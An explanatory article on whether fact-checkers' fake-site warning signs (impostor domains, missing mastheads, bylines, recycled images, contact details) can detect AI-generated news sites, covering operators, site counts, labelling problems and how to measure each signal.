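# Detecting AI-generated news sites with the fact-checkers' checklist of fake-site signals

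## Generated news sites and the fact-checkers' checklist

A generated news site poses as a news outlet, but a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes all or almost all of its articles with little human editing. It resembles older, human-run fake news sites, where people write false or misleading articles themselves or copy them from one another. After the 2016 US presidential election, fact-checkers taught readers to recognise human-run fake sites by outward signs: a web address that imitates a famous one, no list of staff, no author's name on the article, a photo copied from elsewhere, no way to contact the newsroom. Software can look for most of these signs. Search engines, advertisers and researchers now have far more sites to sort through than people can read, so it matters to them whether the same signs also identify generated sites.

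### How operators run a generated site

The operator, the person or organisation behind one or more sites, needs a web address, a page template, access to a model and a steady supply of things to write about, which usually come from other people's journalism. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, interviewed Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has tracked such sites since early 2024. Manach found that operators either translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews into French or had a model paraphrase real journalists' work to avoid accusations of posting duplicates.

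National Today, which the American public relations firm TOP Agency runs, works this way. Harrison Dupré's *A Prominent PR Firm Is Running a Fake News Site* (April 2026) describes how it published a reworded interview from the technology outlet Futurism the evening the original appeared, including a direct quotation but no credit. Harrison Dupré tried to count one day's articles and lost count at around 300. The site files them in dozens of sections, such as Sacramento Today and Cleveland Today. One story called the astronaut Reid Wiseman "John Doe" and his late wife "Jane Doe", so it seems unlikely that anyone reads the articles before publication.

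Generating these sites costs very little. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising, found one group running more than 200 advertising sites for under $2.25 per article page. The group had left its instructions to the model exposed in the sites' code. Its pages were more slideshows with lurid headlines than news, but a news site has the same costs. 404 Media recounts that Jack Brewster wrote in the Wall Street Journal about paying $105 for a complete partisan news site about Ohio politics.

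Most operators want advertising money. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, explain that automated systems place ads without regard to a site's quality, so large brands pay for these pages without knowing it. Manach told Jordaan of two publishers who earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site that Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, kept promoting. Some operators buy an existing audience. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, traced a company, Brown Brothers Media, that acquires established publications and fills them with thousands of AI-written articles a month. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company stopped publishing at the end of September 2026, at least for the time being.

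Others want political influence. CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, had set up at least 300 sites in 2025 by that September, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future. Most of the sites pose as local news outlets that do not exist. The network writes their articles with its own copies of an openly available model, with the built-in refusals removed. Recorded Future examined 35 of the sites aimed at Americans. Only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing ordinary news that a model had rewritten. A fact-checker who checked those 29 sites story by story might find little that was false, which is one reason to examine the site as a whole.

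### How many there are

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has kept the longest-running count of AI-generated news sites. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) began the count with 49 sites in May 2023, and *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) reported 1,121 by November 2024. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006, more than double the total a year earlier, and estimated growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month.

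The newest total is 3,749, which Jordaan cited in mid-July 2026. At the March rate, NewsGuard would have added between 1,200 and 2,000 sites in those four months, but it added 743. Growth may have slowed, or the public total may lag behind the company's database, since NewsGuard's index of reports still showed 3,749 after the company posted its August briefings.

Manach's list is much longer, with more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The counts differ because NewsGuard lists a site only if it meets written criteria, including strong evidence of unsupervised AI text, while Manach avoids automatic text detectors and relies on clues such as how fast an author publishes and what other sites the owner has. Manach also found that fewer than 300 publishers had launched over three quarters of the French sites, so the number of sites is a poor guide to how many people are behind them.

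Neither list comes from a random sample. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, took a random sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They classified 117,069 sites that had at least 15 pages of usable English prose, and found that the share consisting mostly of machine-written text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% for sites archived between January and July 2026. They treat the figure as a lower bound because the inexpensive detectors they used miss text from the newest models. It covers shops, tutorials and company pages as well as news, so it doesn't measure the share of news sites that are generated. Advertising data also show growth. DoubleVerify counted over five times as many low-quality AI-written sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that monthly requests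 for advertisements on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

### Where the checklist comes from

FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, published *How to Spot Fake News* in November 2016, just after Facebook and Google announced that they would cut off advertising revenue to fake news sites. In 2008 FactCheck.org had given readers a list of warning signs for chain emails, starting with an anonymous author, and the 2016 guide adapted the idea to whole websites. PolitiFact (2017), another fact-checking organisation, published a guide in April 2017 based on more than 80 fact-checks it had written while working with Facebook. The guide listed 330 sites and sorted them into parody sites, impostors of news outlets, sites that spread fabricated stories, and otherwise ordinary sites that had run one or two fake stories.

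Five of the signs in this advice are properties that a program could look up without judging whether a story is true:

- An impostor domain, meaning a web address chosen to be mistaken for that of a real news outlet. FactCheck.org's example was abcnews.com.co, which had nothing to do with ABC News. PolitiFact's was CNNews3.com, which imitated CNN's graphics as well as its name. An address such as KY12News.com, which only sounds official, is a weaker case.
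- A missing masthead, the masthead being the published list of an outlet's owner, editors and staff. The Boston Tribune, a site that invented a government pension for Barack Obama's mother-in-law, gave no information about its staff, its mission or its location.
- An absent byline, the byline being the author's name printed on an article. A widely shared story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump had none.
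- Recycled images. The portrait of "Jimmy Rustling", the supposed author of a story on abcnews.com.co, also appeared on a different site above the name "Darius Rubics".
- Missing contact details. The Boston Tribune's contact page listed a Gmail address and nothing else.

Later compilations of fact-checkers' and journalists' advice run to dozens of items, adding private domain registration, imitation of defunct newspapers and heavy advertising. Recent versions also include traces of AI generation, such as leftover prompts and chatbot phrases in the text and logos from an image generator. Meanwhile, educators have recommended the older signs for spotting AI-generated sites. After NewsGuard's first count of these sites, Harvard Chan School's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* advised readers to look in the About Us section for the outlet's owner, leadership and ethical practices.

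The fact-checkers wrote their guides for a person reading one suspicious story, which limits how useful they are to a programmer. They chose memorable examples and did not count how many honest outlets share each sign. A volunteer-run town newspaper may well have no staff page and a Gmail address. A reader who gets a false alarm wastes a minute searching, but a company that blocks sites automatically could cause that newspaper to lose its advertising. The guides also depend on research that a simple check leaves out. Jimmy Rustling's stories would pass a check for a byline, but his biography claimed fourteen Peabody awards that nobody of that name had won.

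### Two separate questions

These signals can find generated sites only if generated sites show them more often than honest news sites do. A researcher can test this by collecting both kinds of site and counting how many show each signal.

A detector trained on human-run fake sites can work on those sites and still fail on generated ones because of how such a detector, or classifier, learns. Someone collects a few hundred or a few thousand sites and labels each one fake or honest. For each site, a program records the signals as numbers, for instance 1 if the masthead is missing and 0 if it is present. The training procedure gives every signal a weight, adds up the weights for each site to get a score, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights until the fake sites score higher than the honest ones as often as possible. The programmer then picks a threshold, flags every site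 that scores above it, and checks the result on labelled sites that were not used in training.

The weights therefore reflect whatever separated fake sites from honest ones in that collection. Suppose, for example, that human-run fake sites often imitate the addresses of famous outlets, while generated sites seldom do but usually lack contact details. A detector trained on the human-run sites would put most of the weight on the address and miss most generated sites. The same five signals could still find them after retraining on generated examples. No published study appears to have trained a detector on human-run fake sites and then tested it on generated ones, so the evidence on this second question is indirect.

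### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of the sought sites that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent sites that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged sites that really are of the sought kind, and it is what matters most to anyone acting on a flag. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all examined sites that are of the sought kind:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

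The numerator is the share of all examined sites that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. A hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, run on 10,000 sites, shows how much the base rate matters.

| Base rate | Sought sites caught | Innocent sites flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 29% |
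| 5% | 400 of 500 | 190 of 9,500 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 160 of 8,000 | 91% |

Every row uses the same detector. He and Govindan make the point with a stricter example, in which 5% of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags only 1% of the others. About one in six flagged sites would then be a mistake, even if the detector caught every mostly machine-written site.

Real base rates depend on where someone uses the detector. Manach found that generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Google Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025, and 33% of the 120 technology sites that Google News recommended most. The share would presumably be tiny among members of a national press association, so most flags there could be false.

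AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random target site above a random non-target site. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how common generated sites are, so a detector with a high AUC can still have poor precision where generated sites are rare. AUC is useful for the second question because it distinguishes two kinds of failure. If generated sites score lower than human-run fake sites but still above honest ones, the AUC stays high, and lowering the threshold fixes the detector. If their scores mix with those of honest sites, the AUC falls towards 0.5, and no choice of threshold will help.

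## Choosing the label and collecting labelled sites

A detector learns to reproduce its labels, so the people who assign them determine what it detects. "Fake news site" is a poor label because people use it for three different properties: publishing falsehoods, publishing machine-written articles, and hiding who or what writes the articles.

### Three properties, four sites

Real sites combine these properties in different ways. Politicono.com belonged to a family of hoax sites that PolitiFact traced to an administrator named Eli Sompo. It published invented quotations about real events, including one in which Sarah Palin called for a boycott of the Mall of America over a black Santa Claus. But every article had a "show facts" button that marked which parts were true.

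Many of the French sites that Manach tracks paraphrase real reporting, perhaps accurately, but name journalists who don't exist.

Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers are harder to label. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a group of such sites aimed at close races for the House of Representatives, including the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the Beacon claims to cover southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories concern one Democratic candidate. A security firm, VisionHeight, linked it to 36 other sites. NPR couldn't find the operators, so it is unclear whether people or a model wrote the stories. *About This Data*, from the news-rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, counts more than 1,000 sites from larger,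 right-leaning networks that imitate local journalism without original reporting.

Finally, a newspaper might have a model draft its match reports, have an editor check them, and tell readers so.

| Site | Publishes falsehoods | A model writes it | Hides who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicono.com | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| French site that paraphrases real news | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
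| Kalamazoo Beacon | Not established | Unknown | Yes |
| Newspaper that discloses AI drafts | No | In part | No |

The right label depends on who will act on a flag. A fact-checker cares about falsehoods, while an advertiser may object to paying for machine text that nobody has read, even if it is accurate. A researcher studying whether the signals transfer needs training sites where people publish falsehoods and test sites where a model writes nearly everything. Neither label should depend on whether a site hides who runs it, because missing mastheads, bylines and contact details are the signals being tested.

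### What the existing lists record

PolitiFact added a site to its list after finding at least one deliberately false story on it, and stopped updating the list on 9 November 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The list is therefore a good source of human-run fake sites, provided the researcher removes ordinary sites that repeated false stories by mistake. For example, the lifestyle site UrbanImageMagazine.com is on the list because it repeated a story about rat meat sold as chicken wings. It told PolitiFact it "had no idea" the story was fake.

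Media Bias/Fact Check covers far more sites, but its label is a mixture. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula for sites reviewed since January 2025. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, then mark four components from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

factuality score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Transparency covers the About page, owner, funding, authors and location. A score from 4.5 to 6.4 means "Mixed", and anything higher means "Low" or "Very Low". A site with the worst marks on everything except fact checks would score 6.0, so by the formula alone it would need at least two failed fact checks to reach "Low". "Low" is therefore mainly a label for falsehood, although reviewers can drop a site by a level or two for poor transparency. The separate label "Questionable" is much broader. A site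 can get it for hiding its owner and authors, or for routinely publishing unreviewed AI text, so the label covers all three properties.

Even the narrower label covers very different sites. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) drew 1,003 unreliable sites from the "Low" and "Very Low" ratings and added some conspiracy sites. Its unreliable group includes vaccine.news, the American partisan site Occupy Democrats and the Russian state broadcaster RT, which is unlikely to lack a contact page.

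NewsGuard's general ratings award up to 100 points across nine pass-or-fail criteria. In NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, avoiding false content is worth 22 points and gathering information responsibly 18. Disclosing the owner is worth 7.5, naming an editor whom readers can contact 5, and identifying the writers 5. A generated site that paraphrased accurate news without credit and named no owner, editor or writers would lose 17.5 points for the missing names and 18 for using other outlets' work without credit. If it were under a year old and had made no clear errors, it could keep the points for corrections and finish with 64.5. Researchers usually count only scores below 60 as unreliable, so they would label this site reliable.

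NewsGuard's list of AI content farms, its name for generated news sites, comes closest to the label that a test of transfer needs. NewsGuard gave three criteria in March 2026:

- A substantial portion of the content comes from AI, according to a text detector made by the company Pangram Labs.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that people wrote the articles.

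Analysts then review the flagged sites and remove mistakes. None of the criteria requires a site to have published a false story. The tracker page by Sadeghi and colleagues, updated five days later, still had a fourth criterion, strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. A newspaper whose editors check AI drafts but don't tell readers about them could meet the other three criteria but not this one. NewsGuard linked 358 of its 3,006 sites to a single operation, Storm-1516, so about 12% of the examples may share one operator's habits.

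Manach's list also labels sites as machine-written, but mostly from circumstantial evidence. Jordaan reports that Manach asks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that journalist exists, which company the legal notice names, and how many other sites share the owner or the advertising account. Manach also considers the formatting and tone of the articles. In Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, Manach says that the sites either plagiarise or make things up, so the articles may be true or false. The French outlet Next, where Manach works, turned the list into a browser extension that warns readers about these sites. On Mozilla's review page for the extension, *Alerte sur les sites GenAI*, a developer wrote that the team had cleared 34 sites after confirming that the warnings were wrong. Those are errors that users or staff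 happened to notice, so they don't give the list's error rate.

### How far the raters agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The sets included those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers. After putting every set on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers found correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no such relation. Expert raters therefore mostly agree about which of two sites is better.

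The raters agree less about where low quality begins. With a cut-off of 0.60, 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated would count as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores outlets for reliability and bias. The gap exists partly because the groups rated different sites and partly because they disagree about the same sites. Breitbart, for example, received about 0.5 from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes but 0.18 from the fact-checkers.

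The six sets also overlap in origin. One of them, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated as low-credibility, and another combines several older lists. Because the Iffy index contains only bad sites, Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a perfect score of 1. Whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers scored 0, therefore got a 1. Anyone who treats unlisted sites as honest will make the same mistake with generated sites, many of which are too new to be on any list.

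Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically and merged everything into one score, which accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Researchers still train models on this score. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), for example, labelled sites below 0.33 unreliable and those above 0.66 reliable, which gives Breitbart, at 0.30, the same label as Natural News, at 0.00. A simple safeguard is to run the analysis with each of two lists, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* did with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Using two lists doesn't help identify machine-written sites, because the ratings that Lin and colleagues compared date from 2022 and measure quality.

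### When the label already contains the checklist

Suppose a rater marks 200 sites as unreliable, 120 for publishing false stories and 80 only for hiding their owners. Half of the 120 also hide their owners. A detector that checks only ownership would catch 140 of the 200 sites, a recall of 70%, but only 60 of the 120 that publish false stories, a recall of 50%. The first figure is higher because it includes the 80 sites that the rater labelled using the same signal the detector checks. This circularity can make the checklist look much better than it is.

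All of these lists except PolitiFact's carry this risk. Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard both mark sites down for secrecy, and Manach checks the byline and the legal notice. Sadeghi and colleagues count a "generic or benign name" among the features that make a site look like a human newsroom, so even a site's name can help put it on the list. Raters without written rules look at similar things. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), a study that had people think aloud while judging news sites, found that experts often relied on information about the authors and on how a site described itself. NewsGuard's criteria covered seven of the eleven criteria the study identified.

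Circularity may be mild for some labels. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, 2026) had a language model check articles from 300 sites listed by Media Bias/Fact Check against web search results, without telling it which site each article came from. A simple classifier then predicted each site's factuality rating from its proportions of true, mixed and misleading articles, giving recent articles more weight. It was right 95% of the time, though it did less well on the rarer ratings. Reviewers' factuality ratings therefore seem to follow the accuracy of the articles closely in this small sample. The result doesn't cover the "Questionable" label, which depends more on secrecy.

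The best remedy is to base the label on evidence that the detector will never see. For falsehood, a researcher can use fact-checkers' verdicts on individual stories or an operator's own admission. PolitiFact quotes one site's About page as saying "NOT all of our stories are true!", and James McDaniel told PolitiFact that he had started UndergroundNewsReport.com to fool Donald Trump's supporters. For machine authorship, the evidence can come from the articles, such as leftover chatbot phrases. The researchers He and Govindan found that every car-maintenance guide published on RAMIndustries.com after ChatGPT's launch began with a stray piece of formatting code, almost certainly from a model. Whoever assigns the label should read the articles with the site's name, bylines and footer removed.

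Text evidence has its own biases. Leftover phrases expose careless operators, who probably neglect their staff pages too, so a collection built this way would make the checklist look more accurate than it is. A text detector misses whatever its makers didn't train it to recognise. NewsGuard's list starts from Pangram's flags, so using that list to test a detector that includes Pangram's score would make the test circular again.

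The search for candidate sites can also be circular if it selects them by a signal on the checklist, such as a missing staff page. Araujo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild*, avoided this by using what readers shared. They started with one story, ideally one that fact-checkers had debunked, and found the Twitter users who had shared it. They then ranked the other sites those users shared, picked a new story from a highly ranked site, and repeated the process. They wanted such a method partly because Brazil had no adequate list of fake news sites and people who publish one risk intimidation and lawsuits. The method would probably miss generated sites that nobody shares, such as most of the CopyCop sites that Recorded Future examined.

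### Sites made for research

Researchers can remove doubt about the label by making the sites themselves. He and Govindan did this for DeGenTWeb because they had no reliable record of which real sites a model had written. They began with 10,000 English-language sites that Common Crawl archived in October 2014, before language models were in wide use, and treated them as human-written. For 1,172 of these, they made a "body-swap" copy. A model wrote a brief description of each sampled page, then wrote new main text from only that description in a fresh session. They rotated among eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a $300 budget limited the number of sites. They also made 328 sites on which a model only polished the original human text, to check whether their detector wrongly flagged them.

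Body-swap sites can test a text detector but not the checklist. Each copy keeps the original page's layout, metadata, sidebar and footer, so a contact link on the 2014 page is still there. A detector that looks only at those parts would give the original and the copy the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 even if the checklist worked perfectly on real AI-generated sites.

Complete sites generated with AI are a closer match to AI-generated news sites. In April 2025 He and Govindan built such sites with two commercial AI website builders, Wix and B12. For the 45 Wix sites they picked random firms from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. ChatGPT described each firm's website in a paragraph, suggested a name for a similar one and outlined 30 blog posts. The researchers entered this into Wix's builder, which produced the home page and standard pages. They then generated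 the posts one at a time, choosing the title, length, style and number of images at random. The 39 B12 sites started from personal blogs.

These sites do have headers, footers and standard pages that the builder chose, so a program could measure their checklist signals. But they imitate company websites and blogs rather than newspapers, so their makers had no reason to buy an impostor domain or invent an editor. If 45 Wix sites all had a contact form, that might show only that Wix's template includes one. Such collections also age quickly. He and Govindan's detector flagged none of the 67 sites they made after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026. A better collection for testing the checklist might come from paying people to build believable local news sites with these tools and leaving the details to them.

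### Dead sites and changed sites

Fake sites often disappear before anyone can measure them. CNNews3.com and the Boston Tribune were both gone by the time PolitiFact published its guide. Media Bias/Fact Check has reviewed 10,808 sources but lists only 9,850 as live, and it regularly deletes inactive sites and impostors of real news brands. Because of these deletions, a researcher who used its current list would wrongly conclude that impostor domains are rare. NewsGuard tracks impostors separately in its *Media Imposter Tracking Center*.

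Archived copies can stand in for sites that have gone offline. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine both keep old pages, but neither keeps every page of a site. If the archive has no contact page, the site may have lacked one or the archive may have missed it. Common Crawl also doesn't run the scripts that some pages use to load their text, so those pages can look almost empty. A dataset therefore needs to record each signal as present, absent or unknown. Without "unknown", sites that went offline long ago, especially human-run fake sites from 2017, would look more suspicious than live ones just because less of them survives.

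A copy of a site must also date from the same period as its label, because web addresses change hands. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. He and Govindan found 1,669 mostly machine-written sites in Bing's search results that had archived pages from before 2023. About a third of them had been almost unused or had no archived pages between 2020 and 2022. Other sites changed under the same name. Employeebenefitscenter.net kept one author's name throughout, but its later posts became shorter and more formulaic. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% shifted clearly towards machine-like text, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. So a label such as "generated" describes a site during a particular period, and the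 dataset should record that period and, if known, the site's operator. Recording the operator lets a later test keep one operator's sites from appearing in both the training and the test data.

### Choosing honest outlets for comparison

If the honest examples are all outlets like Reuters and the New York Times, almost any checklist will seem to work, because large newsrooms publish staff lists and small ones often don't. Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* shows how common the warning signs are among ordinary outlets. By NewsGuard's criteria, 99% of the state's news sites do not repeatedly publish false content, but only 45% disclose their ownership and financing, 61% properly identify who is in charge, and 64% name their writers and give contact or biographical details. A program that flagged every site failing the ownership criterion would flag more than half of Pennsylvania's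 news sites, though almost none of them repeatedly publish false content.

Taking only highly rated outlets doesn't solve this. A site must disclose its owner, editors and writers to score 100 with NewsGuard, so high scorers have already passed much of the checklist. The 2014 sites from He and Govindan are useful as samples of human writing, but they are also a poor comparison, because web design has changed since then and a detector could separate them from generated sites by age alone.

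It is better to match honest outlets to the fake ones by size, age, country, language and subject, and to choose them without looking at their staff or contact pages. The honest outlets should include volunteer-run town papers and newspapers that openly use AI. Sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon fit neither class until someone establishes who or what writes them. Leaving them out would make the detector look better than it will be in real use, so a researcher should keep them as a separate group and report how many the detector flags.

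## Turning the checklist into measurable signals

After collecting labelled sites, a researcher has to describe each one in numbers. A reader understands "no list of staff", but a program needs rules for which pages to open, what counts as a list and what to record when a page fails to load. Two researchers who choose different rules will get different numbers from the same site.

A community group at W3C, the body that sets web standards, worked on this problem for credibility in general. Its early draft, *Credibility Signals* (2018), defines each signal by a plain sentence that an observer can record as true of a particular thing, because a heading such as "article length" doesn't specify whether to count words or characters, or whether to include the title. For the masthead, the sentence might be "On this date, a page within two clicks of the home page named at least one person with an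 editorial job." The group also listed questions to settle before adopting a signal, such as whether independent observers record the same value and how hard the signal is for an attacker to fake.

### Absent, unverifiable and false

For most of these signals, a program needs to record more than whether the information is present. Jimmy Rustling, the invented author on abcnews.com.co, had a byline, a portrait and a biography. The program therefore needs to distinguish between information that is missing, information that nobody can confirm, and information that outside evidence contradicts.

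| Signal | Absent | Unverifiable | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masthead | No page names any staff | The named editor appears nowhere else | The named editor denies working there |
| Byline | No name, or only "Admin" | No trace of the writer outside the site | The writer claims prizes that the records show went to others |
| Images | The author has no portrait | A search finds no other copy | The same portrait appears under another name |
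| Contact details | No address, phone number or email | The street exists, but nothing links the outlet to it | No such street exists |

The other two values are "confirmed", when an independent source agrees, and "unknown", when the program couldn't open the page. The impostor domain signal works differently. Every site has an address, so the only thing to check is whose name, if any, the address imitates.

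Coding these values as 1, 2 and 3 in a single column would be a mistake, because a detector that adds up weighted signals would have to treat a false masthead as exactly three times as suspicious as a missing one. With separate yes-or-no columns, the detector can learn a weight for each value from the training data. False values will be rare, however, because someone has to disprove a claim to record one. If only four sites in a collection of 500 have a provably false masthead, the weight on that column depends on four examples.

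An unverifiable byline should not be counted as false, because a reporter in their first job, or one who writes in a language with little material online, may not appear in search results.

### Impostor domain

The usual starting point is edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. A program compares each site's address with a list of real outlets' addresses and flags close matches. This works for simple misspellings but fails on FactCheck.org's example.

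| Address | Who ran it | Edits from abcnews.com |
|---|---|---|
| nbcnews.com | NBC News | 1 |
| cbsnews.com | CBS News | 2 |
| abcnews.com.co | Hoax site | 3 |

The hoax address abcnews.com.co is three edits away from abcnews.com, since the final ".co" must be deleted. The addresses of two genuine broadcasters are closer to ABC's than that. Flagging every address within two edits would catch both broadcasters and miss the hoax site, and a limit of three would flag all of them.

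The program does better if it first separates the name from the ending. It can't cut at the last dot, because Colombia's .co domain also lets people register names under .com.co. The Public Suffix List, a public file of such endings, includes com.co, so the program can split the address into "abcnews" and "com.co". The name is now identical to ABC's, under an ending that ABC doesn't use. However, ABC News long published at abcnews.go.com, and a program that reduced this address to its registered name would store "go" and never match the impostor. The reference list therefore needs brand names and former addresses as well as current ones.

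The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but a computer stores it as a different character, and the domain name system encodes an address containing it as a string beginning "xn--". Comparing addresses in that form would miss a copy that looks identical to the original on screen. Replacing every character with a standard lookalike before the comparison solves this, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a table for the purpose. The pair "rn", which resembles "m" in many fonts, needs the same treatment.

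Some impostors add words to a famous name. CNNews3.com is four edits from cnn.com, so a program has to look for the known name inside the longer one. The program could split this address into "CNN" and "ews3" or into "CN" and "news3", and a careless search for "time" would also match any address containing "maritime".

The most common false alarms are legitimate sites that share a name with a listed outlet. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation uses abc.net.au, the BBC owns both bbc.com and bbc.co.uk, and the Guardian in Nigeria is a different newspaper from the one in London. Someone has to check who owns each matching site before recording it as an impostor. The most common misses are imitations of outlets too small to be on the reference list, such as local papers. A site named after a newspaper that never existed doesn't imitate a real outlet, so this signal should be marked absent.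 Recording official-sounding names requires a separate column.

### Masthead

The program splits the check for a masthead into three measurements. It records whether it found a staff page, how many people the page names with a job title, and how many of those people it can trace to the outlet through an independent source, such as a press association's directory. It looks for the page by following links in the menu and footer labelled "About", "Staff", "Team" or the equivalent in the site's language.

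Finding an "about" page proves little by itself. FactCheck.org's *How to Spot Fake News* points out that WTOE 5 News, which published the story about the Pope endorsing Trump, had an "about" page that described it as "a fantasy news website". A check for the page's existence would have passed the site.

Software that extracts an article's main text often causes errors because it removes the footers and bylines that these signals depend on. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, describes this problem in grading health pages on matters such as authorship. The extracted text had lost most of the bylines, "Medically reviewed by" lines and footer disclaimers, so the researchers took the signals from a second copy of each page with only the scripts and styles removed. A detector that combines the checklist with a text detector will need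 both copies, since menus and footers would interfere with the text detector.

When a company buys an established newspaper and fills it with generated articles, as Brown Brothers Media did with several publications, the old staff page may also still list real journalists who left long ago. Every name would be traceable, so the program should look for evidence that the journalists worked there during the period the label covers.

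### Byline

A program can sample 30 articles from a site and calculate the share credited to a named person. It should count bylines such as "Admin", "News Desk" and the site's own name as missing, and put credits to news agencies such as Reuters in a separate category. Some honest publications omit bylines on purpose, as The Economist does for most of its articles.

The next measurement is how often the same author's name recurs. Nearly everything on WhatDoesItMean.com, a site of invented stories, appeared under the name "Sorcha Faal". But the share of articles by one author is misleading unless the program also counts output. Suppose a town paper's only reporter writes two articles a day, while a generated site spreads 300 articles a day over 12 invented names. The top author's share is 100% at the town paper and about 8% at the generated site, so share alone would flag the wrong site.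 Daily output per author, at two articles against 25, would flag the right one. Editors who post agency copy under their own login can also reach very high counts, which is another reason to separate agency articles first.

Tracing the author is the hardest check to automate. A search for a common name will almost always find somebody, so the program should require a second match, such as the same outlet, subject or photograph. The search can also miss real authors who are new or use a pseudonym.

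### Images

A program can find reused photos by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when the pictures look nearly the same. Comparing the files themselves would miss resized copies, because resizing a photo changes its file. One common method shrinks the image to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records for each pair of horizontal neighbours whether the left one is brighter. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Two images probably match if their codes differ in only a few bits, say ten or fewer.

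If the bits in the image codes were random and independent, the codes of two unrelated images would differ by ten bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. Comparing 10,000 site photos with a library of a million images takes ten billion comparisons, which would produce about 100 accidental matches. Real photos produce more because many have similar layouts, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Cropping or mirroring a picture can also change its code so much that the program misses a true match. Reverse image search, in which a search engine looks for copies across the web, covers far more pictures than a private library but finds only those the engine has indexed.

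News agencies license the same photograph to hundreds of outlets, so an image match alone doesn't indicate deception. The program should treat news photos and author portraits separately. A news photo is suspicious if an earlier copy has a caption about a different event, but a shared photo with an agency credit should count as normal. A portrait is suspicious if the same face appears under two names, as with Jimmy Rustling and Darius Rubics.

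Image generators weaken this signal. A portrait generated for one site has no earlier copy to find, so a search with no match doesn't confirm that the person exists.

### Contact details

The program collects email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses from the contact page and footer. It can compare each email address's domain with a list of free webmail providers and query the domain name system to see whether the domain accepts mail. It can also use a mapping service to check whether the postal address exists. These checks don't show that an address belongs to the outlet, which requires a company register, a telephone directory or a reply to a letter. Someone has to call during working hours to confirm that a phone number reaches a newsroom, so most researchers could do that only for a sample.

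A free webmail address is a weak sign of a fake site, since volunteer papers use them too. The usual measurement error is to record contact details as missing when they are on the site. Publishers hide email addresses from spammers by writing "at" instead of the @ symbol, loading the address with a script or putting it in an image, and some offer only a contact form. Contact forms should have their own column in the data, since many website templates include one by default.

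### What operators claim and what others confirm

Each of these signals has a part that the site's operator controls and a part that other people supply. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University showed how much the second part matters by watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and often trusted features that are easy to fake, such as official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to see what others had written about it, a method Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

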